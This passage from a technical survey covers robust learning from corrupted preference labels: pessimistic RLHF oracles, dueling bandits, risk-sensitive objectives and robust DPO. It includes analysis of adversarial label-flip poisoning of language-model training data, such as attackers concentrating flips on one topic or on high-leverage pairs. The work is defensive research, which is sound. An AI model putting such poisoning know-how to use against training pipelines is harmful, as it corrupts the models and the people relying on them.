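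Treating the algorithm as a black box raises the number of comparisons needed. Wang and colleagues also modified one algorithm to fit its rewards directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The number of comparisons needed then grew linearly with the eluder dimension instead of cubically, but it also depended on how hard the transitions were to learn.

The method needs a link function that is known and nowhere flat. If annotators always chose the better of two deliveries, the learner would find out that an express delivery beats a standard one and a standard one beats a failed one, but not whether an even chance of an express delivery is worth more than a certain standard one. It therefore could not choose between the routes. If no reward function explains the preferences, for example because they are circular, Wang and colleagues instead look for a randomised policy that annotators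 favour at least half the time against any other, which they find by solving a two-player game with scalar rewards.

This kind of robustness covers small errors in every reward but not large errors in a few, and false labels can defeat it quickly. In the robot example u is about 0.05, so a single estimate that is off by more than 0.0125 removes the true reward function from the plausible set. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so flipping about 0.3 per cent of the answers in one batch can be enough to cause an error that large. The set only shrinks, so the true function never returns, much as active arm elimination never restores an arm it has dropped.

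### One call under uniform coverage

Mandal and colleagues propose three methods for a fixed, corrupted dataset. All three begin with the trimmed estimate θ̂ from the previous section and then call a robust oracle for scalar rewards.

Let ψ(π) be the average feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces, with the features of all H steps joined into one vector. The value of π under reward coefficients θ is then ψ(π) · θ. Let V*(θ) be the largest value that any policy achieves under θ.

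If the comparisons cover all feature differences, θ̂ is close to the true θ⋆ and one call is enough:

- Input: the records that played no part in estimating θ̂, with the reward φ(s, a) · θ̂ attached to every step.
- Calls: one.
- Output: a policy π̂ whose value under θ̂ is within f of V*(θ̂), where f is the oracle's guaranteed error.
- Error: a suboptimality gap of at most f + 2√H · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖.

This is the bound derived earlier for dense reward errors. It holds because V* is Lipschitz with constant √H, meaning that replacing θ by θ′ changes the value of the best policy by at most √H · ‖θ − θ′‖. The theorem of Mandal and colleagues has a larger factor because their Lipschitz lemma allows features of length √d, even though their model limits the length to 1.

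With R-LSVI as the oracle and enough data, f is of order H³ε/ξ. In the one-step example of the previous section, with ten features, the best possible coverage and ε = 0.01 per cent, H³ε/ξ is 0.001. The bound on the coefficient error was 0.22, which adds 0.44 to the guaranteed loss. Nearly all of that loss comes from estimating the reward, so a better oracle would hardly improve the guarantee.

### Searching for the least favourable reward

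Under partial coverage θ̂ may be far from θ⋆, and the learner has only a confidence set Θ of reward coefficients that explain the comparisons about equally well. A pessimistic learner wants the policy with the best worst case. Since comparisons say nothing about a constant added to all rewards, it measures each policy against a reference policy with average features ψ_ref:

maximise over π the smallest value, over θ in Θ, of (ψ(π) − ψ_ref) · θ.

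The oracle solves a different problem, because it takes one θ and finds a good policy for it. Mandal and colleagues therefore reverse the order. They look for the θ under which even the best policy gains as little as possible over the reference, which means minimising

F(θ) = V*(θ) − ψ_ref · θ

over Θ. Reversing the order leaves the optimal value unchanged. The expression is linear in ψ(π) and in θ, and both range over convex sets, since choosing at random between two policies averages their features. The minimax theorem for two-player games therefore applies.

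F is also convex, so any local minimum the search finds is a global minimum. Each policy's value is a linear function of θ, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. For example, suppose the robot knows everything except the reward w at the open gate. The road is worth 0.6 and the park 0.9w, so V*(w) is the larger of the two. Its graph is flat up to w = 2/3 and then rises with slope 0.9. F subtracts a linear term from V*, which keeps it convex.

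A standard way to minimise a convex function with kinks is projected subgradient descent. A subgradient of F at θ is a vector v such that

F(θ′) ≥ F(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

Where F is smooth, this is the ordinary gradient. The learner takes a small step against v, moves back to the nearest point of Θ if it has left the set, and repeats. It still needs to get v from the oracle.

### A subgradient from value estimates alone

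R-LSVI is a zero-order oracle, so for each θ it returns a policy and an estimate of V*(θ) but no subgradient. Mandal and colleagues construct one by Gaussian smoothing. They replace F(θ) by its average over random points θ + ρu, where each coordinate of u is an independent standard normal variable and ρ is a small distance. The smoothed function has no kinks, and its gradient is the average of

[ (F(θ + ρu) − F(θ)) / ρ ] · u.

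Multiplying each random direction u by the slope of F along u and averaging many of these products recovers the gradient. The calculation requires only values of F.

- Input: the set Θ, the reference features, and the half of the dataset that played no part in constructing Θ.
- Calls: at each of T steps, the learner draws K random directions and calls the oracle at θ and at each point θ + ρu. It averages the products, takes a step and projects back to Θ. It then averages the T reward vectors to get θ̄ and calls the oracle once more.
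- Output: the policy that the oracle returns for θ̄.

However, dividing by ρ magnifies the oracle's error. In the robot example, the true slope at w = 0.8 is 0.9. If each estimate of V* can be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, the learner could calculate any slope from −1.1 to 2.9 using the estimates at 0.80 and 0.81. Using 0.8 and 0.9 instead narrows the range to between 0.7 and 1.1. But a longer distance is more likely to span the kink, in which case the calculation averages the slopes on either side. At w = 0.6 the true slope is zero, yet exact values at 0.6 and 0.7 give a slope of 0.3.

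The two errors are of order f/ρ and ρ. Their sum is smallest when ρ is about √f, where it is also of order √f. Under partial coverage, R-LSVI guarantees an oracle error of order √ε, so using it as the oracle gives a search error of order ε^(1/4).

In full, the bound that Mandal and colleagues state is

f + 8√f · (Hd)^(1/4) + (c/γ) · √κ · √(εH) · d^(1/4),

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here c is a constant, γ is again the smallest slope of the link function, and κ is a relative condition number for feature differences.

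The last term comes from not knowing the reward. The true reward parameter θ⋆ and the one least favourable to the comparison policy both lie in Θ, so they fit the labels almost equally well. The mean squared difference between their predicted preference probabilities is therefore at most of order εH√d. Taking the square root gives √(εH) · d^(1/4), and converting probabilities into rewards multiplies this by 1/γ. The factor √κ appears because the comparison policy may produce feature differences that are rare in the data.

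The constants are large. With five steps, ten features, κ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, R-LSVI's f is about 2.5 and the second term is about 34, but the most any policy can lose is 5 if each reward is between 0 and 1. The second term falls below 5 only when fewer than about one record in 20 million is false.

The loss of accuracy from √ε to ε^(1/4) comes from the search method, not from a limit on the information in value estimates. A learner with unlimited time could evaluate F on a fine grid covering Θ and pick the lowest point, with an error of about 2f. But with 50 reward coefficients, even ten grid points per coefficient would require 10⁵⁰ calls, so smoothing gives up some accuracy to make the search feasible.

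It still takes many calls. In the appendix, Mandal and colleagues require T to be of order 1/f and K of order 1/f², so the number of calls is of order 1/f³, or ε^(−3/2) with R-LSVI. Their summary gives ε^(−3) because it uses ε in place of f. At ε = 0.0001, the first rate gives a million calls and the second a trillion, before factors of H and d. The theorem also requires at least as many records as calls, although the algorithm reuses the same half of the dataset for every call.

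### A doubtful step in the proof

The search finds a good θ̄, but the learner needs a good policy. It appears that a policy which is nearly optimal for θ̄ need not have a nearly optimal worst case over Θ, although Mandal and colleagues argue that it must.

Suppose the comparisons establish that a standard delivery is worth 0.4 more than no delivery. Relative to no delivery, a shortcut is worth 0.4 + 0.8w, where w could be anything from −1 to 1 because no annotator has compared the shortcut with anything else. The reference policy makes no delivery. The best policy's advantage over it is 0.4 when w is zero or negative and more than 0.4 otherwise, so w = 0 gives a least favourable reward. But at w = 0 the two options tie, and the oracle may return the shortcut. If the true w is −1, the shortcut is worth 0.8 less than the standard delivery, even if no comparison record is false.

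The same thing happens in rock, paper, scissors. Every move is a best reply to an opponent who plays at random, but a player who always chose rock would soon lose to an opponent who noticed.

The usual remedy is to return a random mixture of the policies the oracle found during the search. In the example, the next step lowers w whenever the oracle returns the shortcut, so the shortcut soon stops being attractive and makes up only a small share of the mixture. Since Mandal and colleagues return a single policy and use the same argument for their third method, the bounds for both methods still need a corrected proof.

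### An oracle that also returns a subgradient

Smoothing would be unnecessary if the oracle returned a subgradient directly. A subgradient of V* turns out to be something quite concrete. Let π be the best policy for θ. If the reward changes to θ′, the learner can still use π and earn ψ(π) · θ′, so

V*(θ′) ≥ ψ(π) · θ′ = V*(θ) + ψ(π) · (θ′ − θ).

This is the definition of a subgradient, with v = ψ(π), so the average feature vector of the optimal policy is a subgradient of the optimal value. In the robot example, the slope of 0.9 is the probability that the park policy reaches the open gate. If several policies tie for optimal, the average feature vector of any mixture of them is a subgradient.

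An online learner could estimate ψ(π) by running π and recording the features, but an offline learner can't run π, and R-LSVI doesn't compute ψ(π). Mandal and colleagues therefore built a new oracle that computes it, based on an approach that treats planning as a linear program.

Let λ_h be the average feature vector at step h, so that ψ is all the λ_h joined together. The expected total reward is the sum of λ_h · θ_h over the steps, which is linear in the λ_h. In a linear MDP, the probability of being in state s′ at the next step is λ_h · μ(s′), so for the λ_h to be consistent with each other, λ_{h+1} must be an average of features over states with those probabilities. The task is to maximise this linear function subject to these constraints.

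The constraints contain the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner cannot solve the program directly. The primal–dual method gives each constraint a multiplier, a price for violating it, and treats the problem as a game between the λ_h and the multipliers. The multipliers that matter are vectors w_h of d coefficients, which play the role of the action-value coefficients in value iteration. The method works as follows:

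1. From the current w_h, define a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α · φ(s, a) · w_h), where α is a step size.
2. Estimate how the objective changes with λ_h and with w_h, from the records for step h.
3. Move λ_h uphill and w_h downhill, and repeat.
4. At the end, return the policy given by the averaged w_h, together with the averaged λ_h as the subgradient.

The second item needs a change of variables. The direct formula for the change with λ_h involves transition probabilities that can only be recovered by inverting Λ_h, the covariance matrix of the features at step h. Mandal and colleagues follow earlier work by Gabbianelli and others in writing λ_h = Λ_h β_h and updating β_h instead. The gradient for β_h is then the average, over the clean data, of

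φ(s, a) · [ φ(s, a) · θ_h + v(s′) − φ(s, a) · w_h ],

where v(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy and coefficients. The square bracket is the amount by which the current action value falls short of the reward plus the next state's value. The learner can compute this expression for each record separately. The gradient for w_h is also an average over records. It compares the features that the current policy would meet at step h with the features that β_h implies.

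False records can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the terms in these averages, apart from variation between random splits. The method therefore replaces every ordinary mean with a robust mean and uses a robust estimate of Λ_h to turn the final β_h back into λ_h. It runs in time polynomial in H and d, and its error f is of order νH²d^(3/2)√ε, where ν is a measure of coverage.

The complete third method is then:

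- Input: the set Θ, the reference features and the second half of the dataset, as before.
- Calls: one per step of subgradient descent. The learner subtracts the reference features from the returned vector, although the algorithm as printed adds them.
- Output: the policy for the averaged reward θ̄.
- Error: 2f plus the same reward term as in the second method.

This analysis does not divide the oracle's error f by a small distance, so f enters the bound linearly and the rate stays at √ε. The number of steps is of order 1/f², which gives about 1/ε oracle calls.

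### A different coverage condition

The better rate requires a different condition on the data. The second method needs a finite relative condition number for the oracle. The third needs a bounded generalised coverage ratio,

ψᵀ Σ⁻² ψ ≤ ν,

where ψ is the average feature vector of the comparison policy and Σ is a covariance matrix of the data. (Mandal and colleagues use the covariance of feature sums over each pair.)

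Neither condition implies the other. If a direction is absent from the data and the comparison policy's feature values along it are 1 and −1 equally often, the values average to zero, so ν can be finite although κ is infinite. Conversely, if both the policy and the data always have the value 0.01 along some direction, the data match the policy perfectly and κ is 1, but that direction alone contributes 0.01²/0.01⁴ = 10,000 to the ratio. Since the bound grows in proportion to ν, such a direction would eliminate the benefit of the better exponent at any realistic ε.

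The third method also keeps the condition on feature differences, because it uses the same set Θ. Only the oracle's own coverage condition changes.

The table compares the three methods at ε = 0.0001. It leaves out constants, logarithms and every factor of H, d and coverage, and allows a failure probability of 5 per cent for the first method.

| Method | Feature differences | Coverage for the oracle | Order of the gap | Gap at ε = 0.0001 | Order of calls | Calls at ε = 0.0001 |
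|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Uniform | Uniform | ε · exp(√log(1/(2δε))) | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |
| Value estimates | Finite κ | Finite κ | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 | ε^(−3/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Subgradients | Finite κ | Finite ν | √ε | 0.01 | 1/ε | 10,000 |

The method that uses value estimates would need ε to be one in 100 million to bring its entry down to 0.01. The subgradient method has the same exponent as R-LSVI with scalar rewards under partial coverage, so learning from preferences does not worsen the exponent. The reward term still contains the factor 1/γ, which is exponential in the range of rewards.

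There is little evidence so far of how this approach performs in practice. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world with linear rewards and leave tests on language models to future work.

### What the caller has to guarantee

A robust oracle protects the pipeline only while its assumptions hold, and the stages before it can break them.

The caller has to know ε or a reasonably tight upper bound on it. R-LSVI doesn't need ε under uniform coverage, but trimming does, because the learner must decide how many records to leave out. Under partial coverage, ε also determines the size of Θ. If the assumed value is too small, Θ may exclude the true reward, and pessimism over the remaining rewards then protects against the wrong ones.

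Reward estimation and policy learning need separate records. Splitting the data once is enough for the first method. The other two call the oracle repeatedly on the same half of the data, and after the first call each new θ depends on the oracle's earlier outputs on that data. A guarantee for one θ chosen in advance therefore doesn't apply. Either the guarantee must hold for all θ at once, or every call needs fresh records, which is infeasible with a million calls.

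The split must also be random and hidden from the adversary. Suppose 30 of 3,000 records (1 per cent) are false. If the adversary knows that the learner will use the last thousand records for the policy, it can put all 30 there and raise the false fraction in that third to 3 per cent. A random third contains ten false records on average, but about 4 per cent of the time it contains 15 or more. The caller should therefore give the oracle a slightly larger ε than the whole dataset's.

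A similar problem arises across the steps of an episode. Nika and colleagues assume that at most a fraction ε of the records at each step is false. This holds if the adversary falsifies at most a fraction ε of whole trajectories, because each trajectory contributes one record to each step. An adversary that could falsify the same total number of records at individual steps might put them all into one step of a five-step task, and a fraction 5ε of the data for that step's regression would then be false.

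Coverage has to be good enough for every reward that the search visits. R-LSVI competes only with policies that the data cover, so its value estimate is close to V*(θ) only if the data cover the best policy for that θ. The theorems for the second and third methods assume an accurate oracle throughout, but the coverage conditions concern only the comparison policy for the true reward. Nika and colleagues identify this mismatch as a main difficulty of the problem.

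Estimated rewards can also fall outside the range the oracle is designed for. R-LSVI as described earlier clips action values at zero, which is correct for rewards between 0 and 1. But φ · θ can lie between −√d and √d for the coefficients these methods allow. A negative reward produces a wrong value estimate unless the caller widens the clipping range, as Nika and colleagues do. The wider range can increase the oracle's error by a factor of up to √d.

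Finally, the search relies on linear rewards. In any decision process, the optimal value is convex in the rewards, but it is not generally convex in the weights of a neural reward model. Subgradient descent on those weights could therefore stop at a reward far from the least favourable one. The first method avoids this problem because it doesn't search, but it would need a different way to bound the error of the estimated reward.

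### Several agents

Nika and colleagues extend the pipeline to games with n agents, where the goal is to learn a Nash equilibrium. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

Under uniform coverage, the learner uses the trimmed reward estimates and their error bounds to compute each agent's highest and lowest plausible reward for every combination of state and actions. For every joint policy, it then computes a high estimate of what each agent could earn by deviating and a low estimate of what the agent earns by following the policy. The difference, summed over the agents, is an upper bound on the Nash gap with high probability, and the learner returns the joint policy with the smallest bound. The corruption term grows like n · ε^(1−o(1)), the same dependence on ε as with one agent.

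With weaker coverage, the data cover only an equilibrium and the policies that result when one agent deviates from it. Each agent has a confidence set of rewards, and the learner must find the rewards that make the gap largest. Smoothing would bring back the ε^(1/4) rate. The primal–dual oracle isn't available either, because according to Nika and colleagues no comparable theory exists for these games. A single agent's best policy maximises one linear function over a convex set of average features, but with several agents there is no single function to maximise, and the set need not be convex when they choose their actions independently.

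Nika and colleagues replace the missing subgradient with an approximation taken directly from the data. They argue that the learner can search for the rewards that maximise the gap of the equilibrium policy, because the policy it returns has nearly the same gap under any reward in the confidence sets. For a fixed policy, the gradient of the gap is the difference in average features between an agent's best deviation and the equilibrium. The learner knows neither of these, so it uses the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the trajectories in each pair, since these cover the equilibrium and its deviations. A robust mean estimates this difference with an error of order √ε.

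The learner takes T₁ steps of projected gradient ascent in each agent's confidence set and averages the results. It then estimates action values under these rewards, with a bonus for poorly covered features, and returns the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The stated bound is of order

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) · n · H^(5/2) · d^(3/4) · √ε,

plus a term that shrinks with more data. C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover feature differences and individual steps. Unlike the single-agent bounds, this one doesn't show a factor for the slope of the logistic function.

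The approximate gradient is the least convincing part of the method. As defined, it doesn't depend on θ, so the search moves in one direction until it reaches the edge of the confidence set. If the same policy generated both trajectories in every pair, the true difference is zero, and with clean data the search barely moves from its random starting point. The coverage condition permits such a dataset because two trajectories from the same policy can still differ. The √ε rate therefore depends on whether the data-generating policies can stand in for the equilibrium and its deviations.

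Both of these algorithms must examine every joint policy, which is infeasible for all but the smallest games. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The learner works backwards through the episode and computes such an equilibrium for each step with Optimistic Hedge, a method in which every agent repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Running it for T₂ rounds adds a term of order Hn²/T₂ to the gap. With three agents and five steps, 4,500 rounds reduce this term to about 0.01, ignoring constants. The running time is quasi-polynomial in the size of the dataset and the number of features, which is slightly worse than polynomial but far better than searching through all joint policies.

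## Handling corrupted preferences without a separate reinforcement-learning oracle

A learner can also handle false labels when it fits a model to the comparisons, and then plan or train as usual. It then needs no robust oracle and doesn't have to meet the conditions on an oracle's input. Most such methods assume that an adversary can change labels but not trajectories, which allows simpler algorithms and often better bounds.

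### Online comparisons with flipped labels

In a contextual dueling bandit, the options change from round to round. The learner picks two of them and observes which one the annotator prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider a strong adversary that sees the chosen pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip up to C labels in T rounds. Both chosen options count towards the regret, so testing a bad option against a good one still adds to it.

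Let x_i be the feature difference between the two options in round i, and let o_i be 1 if the observed label favours the first option and 0 otherwise. The learner estimates the reward coefficients θ by solving

λθ + Σ w_i · (σ(x_i · θ) − o_i) · x_i = 0,

which for the logistic function is weighted maximum likelihood with a penalty on large coefficients. The weights w_i follow the same rule as in the scalar-reward algorithm CW-OFUL, applied to feature differences. A flip changes the equation by w_i x_i, so the weights limit its effect just as they do for a false scalar reward.

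To choose a pair, the learner adds the estimated rewards of the two options to a bonus for the uncertainty of their difference. This favours pairs in which both options look good and past comparisons do not settle which is better. The regret is of order

(d√T + dC) / γ,

where γ is the smallest slope of the link function. Di, He and Gu prove a lower bound of the same order, so for link functions in general a later method could remove only logarithmic factors.

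The lower bound leaves room for improvement with the logistic function, because its proof uses a link with the same slope everywhere. The logistic function has a slope of about 1/4 when two options are nearly equal, which is typical once the learner has found good ones. A second algorithm estimates the slope for each pair instead of assuming the worst. If θ has length at most B, its regret is of order

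d · B^(3/2) · √T + d · B · C/γ + d² · B² · (1/γ² + B/γ).

With ten features, a million rounds, 100 flips and B = 1, the first bound is about 105,000 and the second about 30,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising B to 3 increases 1/γ from 9.5 to 405. The last term of the second bound is then about 149 million, which is more than the 12 million the learner can lose at most. With B = 3, the second bound falls below the first only after about 1.4 billion rounds. The second bound's corruption term still contains 1/γ because the adversary can save its flips for lopsided comparisons, as in the express-delivery example.

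Both bounds assume the learner knows C. If it doesn't, the first algorithm can use √T as a guess, with the same protection and limits as CW-OFUL.

### Objectives that depend on the worst outcomes

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* uses the same weights in multi-step episodes, but its objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share p of episodes. For the delivery robot with p = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of park trips end at the locked gate and the other half earn 0.8, so the park has a CVaR of 0.4. The road always earns 0.6, so a risk-sensitive robot should take it even though the park is better on average.

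After each of K episodes, an annotator compares the learner's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and a strong adversary may flip up to C labels in total. The learner keeps a confidence set of reward coefficients and follows the policy with the highest CVaR under any reward in the set. If it knows the transition probabilities, its regret is of order

(d/γ) · √(K/p) + dC / (γp).

Compared with ordinary expected return, p = 0.2 multiplies the first term by 2.2 and the corruption term by 5. The corruption term grows this much because CVaR gives the worst outcomes up to 1/p times their usual weight, and an adversary can aim its flips at those outcomes. For example, if the robot overestimates the reward at the locked gate by 0.1, the park's estimated mean rises by 0.01, but its estimated CVaR rises by 0.05. The sampling error term grows less because sampling error affects all episodes,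 and the weights average 1 over them.

When the learner must also estimate transition probabilities, the bound for a tabular problem with S states and A actions gains a term of order (H/p) · (SA + S√(AK)). The observed transitions must be uncorrupted. The theorems also require exact planning for CVaR over the whole confidence set, which is practical only in small problems.

The paper's experiment had nine policies, four possible outcomes, 6,000 episodes and p = 0.2. With known transitions and under four kinds of attack with 20 flips each, the weighted method had an average regret of 2,603 to 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that set every weight to 1 and used a larger confidence radius. The weighted method had lower regret in all ten trials of every attack.

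A third method did not allow for corruption, and it sometimes had lower regret than either robust method. In a problem this small, allowing for corruption can add more regret than the corruption itself does. But with 80 flips, the third method's confidence set excluded the true reward in every trial, so its good results had no valid guarantee.

### Several imperfect annotators

Labels can also be wrong because annotators differ in expertise or judgement. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, suppose that M sources each label every comparison. An ideal annotator would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability p⋆, and each source prefers it with its own probability. They assume that, for each source, the absolute differences between this probability and p⋆ add up to at most ω over K episodes.

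For K episodes and M feedback sources, the stated regret bound for an algorithm that combines weighted comparisons with optimistic planning is of order √(K/M) + ω, and the stated lower bound is of the order of the larger of the two terms. Extra sources average out random disagreement but cannot remove an error that all sources share. With a million episodes and ω = 100, going from one source to 25 reduces the first term from 1,000 to 200. Beyond 100 sources, the first term is smaller than ω, and adding more sources hardly helps.

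Pooling the labels without weights can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where an unweighted method has regret of order ω√K, or 100,000 with these numbers, whereas the weighted bound with 25 sources is about 300.

The first term appears too optimistic if the learner does not know the transitions. A hundred annotators can establish how much better an open gate is than a locked one, but their labels contain no information about how often the gate is open. Even with known rewards, learning this can add regret of order √K, which a larger M cannot reduce. Extra sources should therefore reduce only the regret from learning preferences.

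Persistent bias also uses up the budget quickly. A source that is off by one percentage point on every comparison has ω = 10,000 after a million episodes. The paper is purely theoretical.

### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, developers usually train on a fixed set of comparisons. The state is a prompt s, the action is a complete answer a, and an episode has one step. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model already fine-tuned on example answers, and aims to maximise

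E[ r(s, a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ],

where β now sets the penalty for moving away from π_ref. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + a term that depends only on s.

The last term cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's own log-ratios. If a_w is the preferred answer and a_l the rejected one, it minimises the sum over comparisons of

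L = −log σ( β · log( π(a_w | s) / π_ref(a_w | s) ) − β · log( π(a_l | s) / π_ref(a_l | s) ) ).

For example, let β = 1 and suppose π_ref gives each of two answers a probability of 20 per cent. A policy that changes these to 40 and 10 per cent implies a reward difference of 1.39, so it predicts that annotators prefer the first answer 80 per cent of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the labels, without running reinforcement learning.

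### Correcting for random flips at a known rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips each label independently with a known probability q below one half. Their corrected loss is

[ (1 − q) · L(observed label) − q · L(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2q).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the honest label. In the numerator, the honest loss has weight 1 − q when the label is not flipped, which happens with probability 1 − q, and weight −q when it is flipped, which happens with probability q. Its average weight is therefore (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which the denominator cancels. The contributions from the reversed label add up to zero.

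An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, uses a plus sign in the numerator and no denominator. Suppose the true reward difference is 2 and q is 20 per cent. Honest annotators favour the better answer 88.1 per cent of the time, and the flips reduce this to 72.8 per cent. With unlimited data, the three losses give these estimates:

| Loss | Inferred reward difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 |
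| Conservative DPO | 0.56 |
| Corrected loss | 2.00 |

The conservative loss makes predictions more cautious but moves the estimate further from the truth.

Chowdhury and colleagues state a suboptimality gap of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2q) for n comparisons, assuming that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features and that π_ref covers the feature space well. Zhou, Wu and Orabona say that this analysis establishes only a rate of n^(−1/4) in general, and they prove the 1/√n rate for the same method. In 2024 experiments on film-review sentiment and on a dataset of dialogues about helpful and harmless answers, the corrected loss was more robust to random flips than ordinary or conservative DPO. Developers don't know the true flip rate, so in practice they would have to choose q by cross-validation.

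The correction fails when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons concern one topic, and the adversary flips all of those and only those. The overall flip rate is 10 per cent, so the learner sets q = 0.1. If the true reward difference is 2 everywhere, ordinary DPO would give −2 on the targeted topic and 2 on the others. The corrected loss allows for a tenth of the labels on every topic being false, so it gives about −3.7 and 3.7. It exaggerates the false preference because almost all the labels on that topic agree.

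The corrected loss replaces each label, written as 1 or 0, with (label − q)/(1 − 2q), where q is the assumed flip rate. At q = 20 per cent, the two possible values become 1.33 and −0.33, so a flip moves the target by 1.67 instead of 1. Random flips do no lasting harm despite this extra sensitivity, because their effects average out.

### Why the order of privacy and corruption matters

Annotators may also flip labels to protect their privacy. In randomised response, an annotator flips their label with a known probability q before submitting it, so nobody can be sure what they preferred. The privacy parameter in local differential privacy is the logarithm of (1 − q)/q, and smaller values mean more privacy. A parameter of 1 corresponds to q = 26.9 per cent, and 0.1 to q = 47.5 per cent.

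In their ICML 2025 paper, Zhou, Wu and Orabona combine randomised response with an adversary that may falsify up to a fraction ε of the labels. They reduce both reward-based RLHF and DPO to estimating the coefficients of a logistic regression on feature differences. For RLHF with linear rewards, these are the reward coefficients. For DPO with log-linear policies, they are β times the difference between the coefficients of the best policy and those of π_ref. In both cases, they estimate the coefficients with the corrected loss and use the estimation error to bound the suboptimality gap.

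Let c = 1/(1 − 2q). Under uniform coverage with constant ξ, the bounds for RLHF have these terms:

| Order of events | Corruption term | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then privacy | ε/(γξ) | c/(γξ√n) |
| Privacy, then corruption | cε/(γξ) | c/(γξ√n) |

If the adversary acts first, the annotator's random flips also reverse some of the false labels. On average, a false label then shifts the submitted one by only 1 − 2q, and the correction scales this back up to 1. If the adversary changes labels after the random flips, each change shifts the label by the full 1, and the correction magnifies this to c. With a privacy parameter of 1, c is about 2.2, so corrupting 1 per cent of labels after the flips does as much damage as corrupting 2.2 per cent before them. With a parameter of 0.1, it does as much damage as corrupting 20 per cent before them. The second order naturally arises when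 annotators randomise their answers themselves and an attacker later tampers with the stored dataset.

Under partial coverage, the √ε corruption term is also multiplied by c if privacy is applied before corruption. Zhou, Wu and Orabona think that the factor of c is unavoidable under uniform coverage but that √c might be enough under partial coverage.

In their analysis, pessimistic RLHF needs coverage only of the comparison policy relative to the reference, but the bound for DPO requires coverage of every policy in the class, because DPO has no measure of uncertainty to keep it away from poorly covered answers. They cite a proof that standard DPO cannot avoid such a requirement.

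They tested the corrected loss on GPT2-large, a small language model, with 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. The loss performed better when labels were corrupted before the privacy noise was added than when they were corrupted afterwards, and the difference grew with stronger privacy. However, the experiment chose which labels to corrupt at random, and when corruption came last, those labels always ended up false. With 10 per cent corruption and a privacy parameter of 1, corrupting last makes 34.2 per cent of the final labels false, compared with 31.5 per cent when corruption comes first. The result is consistent with the theory, but the experiment did not test an adversary that selects its targets.

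*SquareχPO* also has guarantees for labels that are both private and corrupted. It extends to preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it has not yet been tested thoroughly in experiments.

### Limiting the damage from chosen flips

Poisoning studies have generally found that flipping deliberately chosen labels can do more harm than flipping the same number at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore considers an attacker that may flip any C of the N labels in a dataset. The learner knows an upper bound on C but not which labels are false.

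Their method relies on a property of DPO with log-linear policies. Let x be the feature difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and P the probability that the policy assigns to the honest label. An honest label pulls the coefficients along x with strength β(1 − P). A flipped label pulls them in the opposite direction with strength βP. Flipping a label therefore changes the pull by βx in total, whatever the current policy is, so the learner can compute before training how much damage flipping each pair's label could do.

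Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the C pairs with the longest x and trains on the rest. Unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, it selects the pairs to remove without using their labels, so it also discards uncorrupted comparisons between very different answers. A softer version reduces the weight of pairs with long x gradually.

Yang and colleagues measure how far the gradient on the attacked data can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. Their bound adds the honest information lost by trimming to

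C · δ / (N − C),

where δ is β times the length of the longest remaining x. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and 100 of 10,000 pairs have an x of length 2, while the rest have length 0.2. If the attacker can flip 100 labels, it can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.002. Trimming reduces the attack's effect to about 0.0002, but the closed-form bound on the lost information is 0.0022. The total is 0.0024, which is worse than no defence. In general, this closed-form bound is never smaller than the worst case for ordinary DPO. Trimming helps when the discarded pairs would have taught the policy much the same as the remaining ones, which depends on the data.

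Dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the distance between the attacked and clean coefficients, but the curvature can be tiny. With ten features in this example, the curvature is at most 0.00001, so the bound is at least 240. Adding a quadratic penalty increases the curvature but pulls the policy towards π_ref.

Experiments on three public preference datasets showed the same trade-offs. Hard trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on pairs with a long x, and the softer version kept more of the information from uncorrupted pairs. These tests mainly used log-linear policies, with only preliminary runs on small nonlinear ones.

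### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | Horizon | Coverage | Source of false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di, He and Gu | One step, online | The learner explores | Strong adversary, up to C flips |
| *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | H steps, online | The learner explores | Strong adversary, up to C flips |
| Shi and colleagues | H steps, online | The learner explores | M sources, each with total deviation up to ω |
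| Chowdhury and colleagues | One step, offline | Good coverage of the feature space | Chance, at a known rate |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, RLHF | One step, offline | Comparison policy or all directions | Adversary, fraction ε, plus private flips |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, DPO | One step, offline | Every policy in the class | Adversary, fraction ε, plus private flips |
| Yang and colleagues | One step, offline | All trained directions in the remaining data | Adversary, up to C flips |

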